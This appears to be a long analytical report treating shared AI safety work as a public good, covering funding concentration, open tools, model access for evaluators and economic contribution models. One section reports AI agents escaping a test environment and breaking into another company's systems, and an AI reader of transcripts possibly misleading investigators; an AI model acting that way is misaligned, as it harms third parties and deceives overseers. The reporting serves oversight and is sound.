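How much a withdrawal hurts also depends on how separate contributions combine. Economists usually assume that they add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also studied best-shot goods, in which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link goods, in which only the smallest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three cases with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work its builders put into a wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

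Suppose four developers contribute 50, 20, 15 and 15 units of effort, and the one contributing 50 stops. If supply is the sum of all contributions, it falls from 100 to 50. If supply is the largest single contribution (the best-shot rule), it falls from 50 to 20. If supply is the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule), it stays at 15 when the leader's effort no longer counts toward the result, and drops to zero when it still does.

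A shared library of test scenarios is roughly the sum of what each developer contributes. If the leader leaves, the others may replace some of its contribution. In Varian's model, each participant has a total it would be willing to pay for alone, and the one with the highest total supplies everything. Suppose the leader's total is 100 new scenarios a year and the next highest is another company's 60. While the leader supplies 100, the other company adds nothing, because it already has more than it would pay for. Once the leader leaves, that company supplies 60, which is a fairly mild decline from 100.

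The earlier example of the $10 million testing tool ended worse because half a tool is useless. A scenario library can be any size, so a smaller supplier can still provide something useful. But Varian's result assumes that the next company has the money and staff to start, and getting them may take time.

A technical breakthrough is more like a best-shot good, which depends on the single best attempt rather than the combined effort. Blomquist and colleagues suggest the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified. If the leader has already published the method, others can still use it after the leader withdraws. If the leader is still searching for one, everyone else has to rely on the second-best team, which may be almost as good or far behind.

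Safeguards against misuse are close to a weakest-link good, because someone who wants help making a weapon can try one model after another until one complies. If the leader cut every outside grant but kept the safeguards on its own models, the weakest link would be no weaker. If it dropped those safeguards and kept selling the models, extra spending by its rivals couldn't make up for the loss. In Varian's model, the rivals would have no reason to do more than match the leader's reduced level, though real companies also worry about customers and lawsuits.

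Hirshleifer found that the usual shortage of public goods is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. Free riding is harder under the weakest-link rule because everybody's effort is necessary. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that supported this finding.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, allows for "weaker-link" goods, in which low contributions count for more than high ones but all of them matter. Misuse safeguards are probably weaker-link goods, since a careless developer with a weak model is less dangerous than a careless developer with the best model.

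In Scott Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, open standards are coordination goods, whose supply depends on everyone doing the same thing. They need no cost-sharing, but enough participants have to join. A leading developer that stopped paying for a standard but still followed it would do little harm. It would do more harm if it adopted a different standard and took many users with it.

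### Safety knowledge with other uses

Blomquist and colleagues probably give the fullest treatment of AI safety as a public good, in a paper published in March 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They distinguish safety itself from the means of achieving it. If AI systems are safe, people everywhere benefit, including those who paid nothing, but the tools and resources that make the systems safe may still be rival or excludable. They argue that safety knowledge tends to spread eventually, even when a company restricts it for a while.

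They recommend no particular policy, and they see risks in the public-good label. Companies may do less research if they expect to pay for it and then share the results. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could also help the leading developers avoid their own responsibility for it.

The most serious difficulty the paper identifies is the "safety-capability paradox". Research into a model's internal workings may help people supervise it, but it may also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. Some safety work, such as shutdown mechanisms, incident response plans and tools for detecting harmful content, is fairly easy to separate from this problem. Other work, including improvements in reliability and methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, is closely tied to making models more capable. The paper suggests sharing sensitive results through trusted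 intermediaries, or publishing the principles and withholding the details.

Commercial value probably makes safety research more likely to continue but less likely to be shared. Research that also improves a product pays for itself, so a developer would have good reason to continue it after withdrawing. But the developer would also have the strongest reason to hide those results from competitors, so outsiders could lose the benefit of research that was still going on. Work with less commercial value is easier to publish but also easier for a company to cut.

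Because some safety research can be misused, the public-good test is a poor guide to what should be published. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps both the engineers who fix it and the people who want to exploit it, so publishing it may do more harm than good. If a developer stops publishing such details, safety doesn't necessarily suffer, provided the people who can fix the problem still receive them.

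### Whether safety is too mixed to be one good

If safety work has to be sorted this way, someone could fairly object that "AI safety" isn't a single thing that anyone could supply or withdraw. The people who call it a public good don't agree on what they mean. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements from 2024. A group of leading AI scientists meeting in Venice meant mainly technical safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, by 21 researchers and policy specialists, used the term for scientific knowledge, and a Chinese report released in Shanghai used it for the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included all of these and infrastructure.

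The objection to the premise is correct, because "shared safety work is a public good" is too broad. A defender should claim only that published findings, open tools, open standards and published test scores are public goods. That narrower claim is still enough to raise the free-rider problem.

Shared safety work can still be compared with the 1930s even though only some of it is a public good. Kindleberger's stabiliser also supplied both kinds of good: trade, from which countries could be excluded, and crisis lending, which helped everyone. He was describing a country that did several jobs at once and had no replacement for any of them. A developer might supply most of the open tools but hardly any of the grants, so its total safety budget would be a poor measure of how much the others depended on it.

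## Whether any developer is the dominant supplier

The second premise is that one developer supplies so much shared safety work that the others could not quickly replace it. This is false for grant money, because the dominant supplier is a foundation. It is probably also false for published research and open tools, though the counts are poor. It is true for model access, where each developer has complete control over its own models.

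### Most grant money comes from one foundation

The most detailed current figures are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a nonprofit platform for charitable grants. The bulletin, dated 1 November, lists thirteen funders, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share of listed total | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share of listed total |
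|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

If any funder of AI safety has a hegemon's share, it is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which doesn't develop AI models. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its giving is still rising, but its share is falling because other funders are growing faster.

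Of the funders on the list, the OpenAI Foundation comes closest to giving a developer's own money. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so what it can give depends partly on OpenAI's share price. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. If it also gave nothing in 2026, that year's total would fall from $1,852 million to $1,602 million, still nearly three times the 2025 total.

The $1 billion for Coefficient is the most important number in the table, but it is also one of the least certain, because it covers all catastrophic risks and not only AI. A stricter count would include only publicly known grants. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient's two relevant funds had listed about $287 million of grants for 2026, and three awards missing from those lists add at least $240 million. Using the resulting figure of about $527 million lowers the overall total and makes Coefficient's share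 38 percent. That share is probably too low, since it compares known grants from an unfinished year with full-year forecasts for everyone else. Even so, $527 million is twice what Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation.

The 2025 share is more reliable. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Using that figure instead of $409 million lowers its share only to 69 percent.

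Some money also appears twice in the table. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own small grants, and another fund on the list makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund doesn't think this double counting changes the overall picture much. But because the table lists organisations rather than donors, it probably makes the field look less concentrated than it is. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he was one of the first backers of a new fund, Lightcone Commons.

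Several other entries are educated guesses. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, based on the foundation's statement in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That programme includes defences against biological and cyber attacks and work on AI's effects on young people, so the amount for shared safety work may be much smaller. The foundation hadn't published a list of those grants by November. The money is also so new that few researchers can have come to depend on it.

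Coefficient itself probably counts as a dominant supplier, because the other funders almost certainly could not have replaced it quickly in 2025 and probably still can't in 2026. To do so, they would together have to give about 2.2 times what they plan to give in 2026. Their combined total rose from about $157 million in 2025 to a planned $852 million in 2026, which suggests that new money can arrive quickly, but the list overstates the increase because it has no 2025 figures for two of them.

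The funding of FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, shows a similar pattern. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, with Coefficient listed first. Developers contributed to only one of the five, the AI Safety Fund, which holds a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes it as a joint effort with philanthropists. Another funder, Astralis, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, so a developer's withdrawal would not directly reduce its grantees' funding.

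### Developers as minority partners

Developers also give some money outside Manifund's list, usually alongside others. The largest joint effort with clear figures is a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund's backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, several foundations, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

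OpenAI is the only one of these companies with a clear published figure for its contribution. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is at most 21 percent of the fund. The average project received roughly £450,000, so the grant would pay for about twelve projects. OpenAI said that its grant created no new programme and had no influence over the selection, but let the fund accept more proposals that experts had already reviewed. If OpenAI had pulled out, the fund would have been smaller but otherwise the same.

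UK AISI would be harder to replace. It has the reviewers, the list of applicants and the standing to bring governments and rival companies into one fund, which makes it a focal point, as Eichengreen thought the Bank of England was. The institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The largest shared fund of its kind may therefore pause even if no developer withdraws.

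Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips, has made a nominally larger pledge. In October 2026 it promised five years of computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia values the computing at $250 million, or about $50 million a year. Manifund leaves the pledge out of the main table. The computing may be very useful to a team that lacks it, but it can't be used to pay researchers' salaries.

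All these figures leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams. A company could make no outside grants and still be a major supplier of shared safety work if it published enough of its research.

### Research has many producers and no good count

The best recent attempt to count the people in the field was a project for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by the contractor who did the counting, describes a several-week effort in spring 2026 to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. The notes omit the totals, which are reserved for a formal report from MATS, but explain why any total will be rough.

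Some people hold posts at several organisations, so a simple headcount includes them more than once. Contractors, including the project's author, may not be counted at all. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups, some of which don't work on AI, and helps Coefficient administer grants, so adding its budget to everyone else's would count some dollars twice. The project also relied almost entirely on public information, which probably limits it more for companies than for charities that publish staff lists.

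The available numbers cover only individual organisations. UK AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, though not all of them work on research that it publishes. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 during 2026. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, has a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years. To supply most of the published research, one developer would have to produce more than these organisations, the universities and all the other developers combined. That seems unlikely because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a good deal of safety research, but confirming it would take a proper count.

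Safety research drops off quickly below the top few companies. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* concludes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, "basically don't have safety teams". This is one outsider's opinion, based on public information. If it is roughly right, only two rivals would be obvious candidates to replace a developer that stopped publishing safety research.

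Staff numbers are an unreliable measure of supply. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees. Its only public output appeared to be a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. It has added almost nothing to shared safety work so far, whatever its researchers have discovered.

Counting papers would avoid that mistake but introduce others. It would give a small test of one model the same weight as a method that everybody later adopts. For a best-shot good such as a technical breakthrough, a developer with a tenth of the papers might still have the only one that matters. A count would also miss research that companies don't publish.

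A developer's importance as a supplier depends on the kind of research. OpenAI argues that the leading developers are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. A developer has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible, because an outside team can't easily study how training changes a model if it can't see the training. OpenAI accepts that companies have no particular advantage in many other areas. A mathematician can work on a proof about AI systems without OpenAI's servers, for example, and the Alignment Project funds work in fields as varied as cryptography, economics and cognitive science.

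Even in the first kind of research, methods are easier to replace than measurements. Suppose Anthropic stopped publishing work on how to detect deception in its models. Researchers at Google could develop a similar method on Google's models and publish it for others to try on theirs, but they couldn't report whether Anthropic's next model was deceptive.

### Who owns the tools and standards

A developer's tools can outlast its support if someone else already maintains them, and for several of the main ones this is the case.

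Inspect is a widely used open-source framework for testing AI models. It gives a model a set of tasks, records what the model does and scores the results, and it works with models from all the main developers. The UK AI Security Institute wrote it, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over Petri. British taxpayers therefore pay for a good part of the work. Inspect has never belonged to a developer, so no developer could end it by withdrawing.

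Petri runs on top of Inspect. Anthropic could fairly be called Petri's dominant supplier in 2025, but since the handover it no longer is, at least formally. The weak point now, if there is one, may be that two important tools rely on the same nonprofit, Meridian Labs, which could run short of money or staff even if no developer changed its policy.

The Model Context Protocol has a similar history. It is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Before it existed, developers often had to write a separate connection for each combination of model and program. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and rivals including OpenAI and Google adopted it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit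 that hosts many shared software projects. The existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions.

The protocol is an imperfect example because its main purpose is convenience, not safety, but it does show how a developer can make itself less necessary. Rivals are more willing to follow a standard that a competitor can't change at will, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to give up control. A developer may not have that reason with a tool that mostly helps outsiders find faults in its models.

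Other tools and standards never depended on a developer to exist. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, makes Docent, which helps people analyse long records of what AI agents did. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. In September 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, launched an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents develop among themselves. Developers also rely on some tests made by outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* cites, as examples, the nonprofit METR's test of how long a task a model can complete and SecureBio's test of whether a model can help with difficult virology.

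If OpenAI stopped supporting shared tools, METR's test would still exist, but METR would have more trouble running it on OpenAI's unreleased models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

### Each developer controls access to its own models

Anyone can pay to use most released models, and outsiders can learn a lot that way. But ordinary customers can't use models still in development, and they usually can't switch off the safeguards on released ones. OpenAI has given some outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Testers need models without safeguards because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to do so.

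For access of this kind, every developer is the dominant supplier, because each supplies 100 percent of what exists for its own models. This differs from Kindleberger's case, in which the United States had the money to lend in Britain's place in 1931 but didn't, because Google can't provide access to OpenAI's models even if it wants to. Free riding therefore has little to do with the problem, and no k-group of other companies can solve it by sharing the cost.

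A developer's withdrawal would also do narrower damage than the loss of a lender to the whole world. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If Google had refused, METR could still have studied the other three companies' models, but the public would have had to rely on Google's own account of its models.

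Models with open weights are an exception. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can test or retrain the model, and the developer can't take back the copies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's retraining service for safety research on such models. If the company cancelled the grants, researchers would lose the credits but keep the models. Open models can help answer general questions, such as whether safeguards survive retraining, but they don't help anyone check a closed model at another company.

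### What investigators could and could not see at OpenAI

The terms of one inquiry show how much control a developer keeps even when it cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and on 26 August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

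Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the seven questions they would answer and the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company published its own 37-page account on the same day. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

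They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they reported that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. They never had access to the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

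METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its three reviewers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a minute. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and described some of the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled the reviewers on purpose.

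A foundation could have covered the $400,000, but it could not have supplied the transcripts or a version of the model without the filters that at first blocked the investigators' work.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted, and praised the company for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in after an accident. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

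A developer can have some influence over a report without withdrawing access, because an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be careful about what it writes. Having someone else pay the evaluator removes one source of pressure but not this one.

Anthropic kept similar control in a later study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, and METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, but readers still have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

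### The October 2026 firings

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. The two sides disagree about why the three were dismissed.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It has not published the details. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

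In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

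An outsider can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision, and the three cases may have different explanations. One concern in the letter doesn't depend on who is right. Forlini quotes the researchers' fear that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". Outside evaluators rely on employees to explain what the data mean and to point out what is missing. The METR investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If staff come to think such conversations could get them fired, an evaluator may learn less from the same formal access.

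### Promises of deeper access

OpenAI did not end METR's access outright, as the researchers had feared, at least in the short run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company for a time. Whether METR's access is limited in scope, as the researchers also feared, is still in dispute.

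In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and review some of the company's internal tests for deception and other bad behaviour. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff that Transluce sends, may request redactions, and can block publication of any results about internal-only models.

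Transluce accepts no payment, controls the text of its report apart from the redactions, and will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections make a refusal of access visible, but they don't let Transluce overrule it.

Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the company had retreated. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat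 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

Altman's promise followed a similar pledge by Anthropic. One developer can't replace the access another provides, but one company's offer can evidently pressure another to match it. That pressure might weaken if a leading developer withdrew.

Access can also stop and start again quickly. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in 2026 after incidents during testing, then resumed them with stricter rules for the testers. The halt was a safety measure, not a withdrawal of support, but no other company could have provided the same tests while it lasted.

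Donors can't supply access themselves, so their best hope is to make developers more willing to grant it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of between $5 million and $20 million for inspections in which rival developers help check one another's systems under independent supervision. They would look for security problems before a model's release, such as a model escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, has promised at least $5 million. Rivals have the skills to inspect each other properly, but a developer may be more reluctant to show its systems to them than to anyone else. The prize is small compared with what these companies spend, so it might persuade a developer that was already inclined to agree, but it can't force a developer to take part.

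## How much supply is lost when the largest contributor leaves

Nobody else can provide access to a developer's models, but other companies could replace its money, staff time and tools if they wanted to. The third premise is that they wouldn't, and the fourth is that supply would then collapse. Economists' standard model of how much people voluntarily contribute to a shared good helps show when these two premises would be true.

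### A model of voluntary contributions

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the general version. Each party divides a fixed amount of wealth between private use and a shared good, choosing the split that suits it best given what the others contribute. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party wants to change its contribution while the others keep theirs the same. The paper shows that under weak assumptions there is only one such outcome, so the model gives a definite answer about how much remains when a contributor leaves. The model adds contributions together, which suits grants and staff time better than weakest-link goods such as misuse safeguards.

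Call company i's wealth w_i, its contribution g_i and the total supply G. The others' contributions, G − g_i, work like extra wealth that somebody has already spent on the good. Suppose each company wants the good to equal 20 percent of its own wealth plus the others' contributions. A company that gives anything then chooses g_i so that:

G = 0.2 × (w_i + G − g_i)

The other 80 percent is what the company keeps for private use, w_i − g_i. It therefore keeps four times the total supply, which gives a simpler rule:

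g_i = w_i − 4G

A company with wealth of 4G or less gives nothing, because there is already as much of the good as it would pay for.

Suppose the leader has wealth of 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit. If it is the only contributor, G = 100 − 4G, so it supplies 20. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, call the level of supply at which a party stops giving its "free rider inducing supply". Here that level is a quarter of the party's wealth, or 2.5 for a company with 10, 15 for one with 60 and 20 for one with 80. Companies with wealth of 80 or less therefore contribute nothing while the leader supplies 20.

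If the leader leaves and n equal companies remain, their contributions sum to G = W − 4nG, where W is their combined wealth, so G = W / (4n + 1). This is a special case of a formula for identical contributors derived in *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003). Four companies with wealth of 10 each supply a total of 40/17, or about 2.4. Two with 60 each supply 120/9, or about 13.3, and one with 80 supplies 80/5, or 16.

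| Who remains | Combined wealth | Each gives | Total supply | Fall from 20 | If the minimum usable supply is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies with 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 88% | Collapse |
| Two companies with 60 | 120 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33% | Collapse |
| One company with 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 20% | Decline |

Together, the two companies with 60 each have 50% more money than the single company with 80, but they supply less because each relies on the other to contribute. If they merged and kept the same rule, they would supply 24.

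Adding more small companies barely increases supply. One company with wealth of 10 supplies 2, four such companies together supply 2.4, and a hundred supply 2.49. The total never reaches 2.5, because at that level each company would stop giving. As long as every company follows the 20 percent rule, supply after the leader's exit lies between a fifth and a quarter of the largest remaining company's wealth. That company's wealth therefore matters much more than the number of companies.

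How the money is divided between the companies also affects the total, but only when a transfer is large enough to change who contributes. If one of the companies with 60 transfers 5 to the other, the richer one then contributes 11.7 and the poorer one 1.7, and the total is still 13.3. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the large literature on this "neutrality" result. If the company transfers 15 instead, leaving the two with 75 and 45, the poorer one stops contributing and the richer one supplies 15 alone.

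The example also shows why it is hard to infer the third premise from the second. In all three cases, one company supplied everything before the withdrawal and the rest supplied nothing, yet the loss could be anywhere from 20 to 88 percent. A company's present contribution is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the leader left. For example, how much the OpenAI Foundation would give if Coefficient Giving stopped depends on its wealth and on how much it wants the work done.

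### When too little is as bad as nothing

Suppose that users need a supply of at least 15. The four small companies were far below that level, and the company with 80 still supplies enough. The two companies with 60 fall short by only 1.7, but if nobody makes up that difference in time, a decline of a third becomes a collapse.

If the two companies knew about the minimum, however, they might act as a k-group and give 7.5 each. They might also both give nothing, since one company's 7.5 is wasted if the other doesn't match it. Either outcome can be stable if the good is worth 7.5 to each company but not 15. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to pay.

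A foundation that tried to close the gap of 1.7 by simply adding money would have to give 15. The two companies would cut back as it gave, so each extra dollar would raise the total by only 11 cents, and both companies would have stopped giving altogether by the time supply reached 15. Matching their contributions would cost much less. Under the usual mathematical form of the 20 percent rule, a promise to add 12.5 cents to every dollar the companies give leaves their own spending at 13.3 and brings the total to 15, at a cost of 1.7. Faias and colleagues cite a more general finding that small matching grants can leave everybody better off if all the parties are already contributing.

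A government could also make the companies pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that requiring developers to join an insurer they jointly own would in effect require them to join a shared venture in safety research. This would remove the need for trust, but it requires a law.

Some shared safety work probably has no sharp minimum. If a model answers about half of a benchmark's 300 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of the score (roughly, the typical size of its random error) is about 2.9 percentage points. Removing a third of the questions raises it to 3.5 points. The scores are then less precise but still usable for most purposes.

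The fourth premise is more plausible for an investigation into whether a model can help make a weapon than for a library of test questions, because an incomplete investigation might miss the most important finding. It is also more plausible for research with high fixed costs, which needs a minimum amount of funding because a team must have computing power and experienced staff before it can produce anything.

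### Slow, uncertain or costly replacement

In the basic model, the remaining companies respond at once. In practice, a successor has to notice the gap, approve a budget and hire people, and the good may lose its value in the meantime.

Suppose the leader's 20 measures the usefulness of a set of tests, and that without upkeep the tests lose 40 percent of their value a year, as in the earlier benchmark example. They would fall below 15, the minimum for usable tests, in just under seven months. The company with 80 would maintain a supply of 16, but if it took a year to start, users would spend about five months without usable tests. A research method that lost only 10 percent a year would stay above 15 for about two years and nine months, so the same company could take a year to start and still take over before the method fell below that level.

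Companies may also wait on purpose, each hoping that a rival will do the whole job first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The delay happens because companies don't know each other's costs and benefits. If they did, the one with the lowest cost relative to its benefit could see that it would end up doing the job anyway, and it might start immediately.

A related problem arises when companies have to decide once, without consulting each other. *Let George Do It* discusses a model of this by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, who called it the Volunteer's Dilemma. Suppose that any of n companies could supply the good at a cost of c, and that each would gain b from having it, with b greater than c. A company that acts is sure of b − c. A company that leaves it to the others gets b if at least one of them acts and nothing if none does. It is indifferent between the two when the chance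 that nobody else acts equals c/b. If every company is equally likely to act, the chance that nobody acts at all is:

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the cost is half of the benefit, there is a 25 percent chance that neither of two companies acts. With ten companies, the chance that none acts rises to 46 percent. In this model, a gap becomes more likely as the number of possible successors grows, even though any one of them would gain by filling it alone.

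A public announcement can largely solve this problem, because once one company has committed, the others can stop guessing. Naming a successor before leaving works even better, as Anthropic did when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs. Predictions are less reliable without such information. Barbieri and Malueg note that economists understand the contribution model well when everyone has full information, but much less well otherwise.

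Withdrawal can also scatter a skilled team. If the company with 80 still spends 16, but training newcomers raises the cost of each unit of work by 25 percent, it supplies only 12.8. Any cost increase above about 7 percent takes its supply below 15, so the margin is fairly thin even in this case, the most reassuring of the three.

A rival could hire the departing researchers, or a group that left together might start a nonprofit and carry on much of the same work. But if rivals put them to work on products, shared safety work would lose their skills. Some of their knowledge would also be specific to their old employer's internal systems and of limited use elsewhere.

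### What a company gains from contributing

The basic model predicts that no one else will contribute while the leader does. This is wrong for AI safety, where several developers and foundations contribute at the same time.

The model fails for charities in much the same way. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that under the model's assumptions, the share of people who give shrinks toward zero as the population grows, and concluded that people must also have other motives. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) proposed that people gain something from the act of giving as well as from what the gift achieves. Economists call this private gain "warm glow", and people get it only from their own donations.

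Companies get similar but more material benefits from contributing. Safety research may make a developer's own products more reliable, help it recruit researchers who care about safety or want to publish, and improve its reputation with customers and regulators. These benefits give a leader a reason to stay and rivals a reason to contribute even when somebody else is paying.

A small change to the example shows how much this could matter. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a model in which each giver tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

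(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here x is what the giver keeps, G is the total supply, g is the giver's own contribution, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weight α measures how much the giver cares about the total, and β measures how much it gains from contributing. Setting α to 0.2 and β to zero gives the original example.

If β rises to 0.05, each of n equal companies with wealth w gives w × k / (0.75 + k) after the leader leaves, where k = 0.2/n + 0.05. The four companies with wealth of 10 supply a total of 4.7 instead of 2.4. The two with 60 supply a total of 20 instead of 13.3, which takes them above the minimum of 15. The company with 80 also supplies 20, up from 16.

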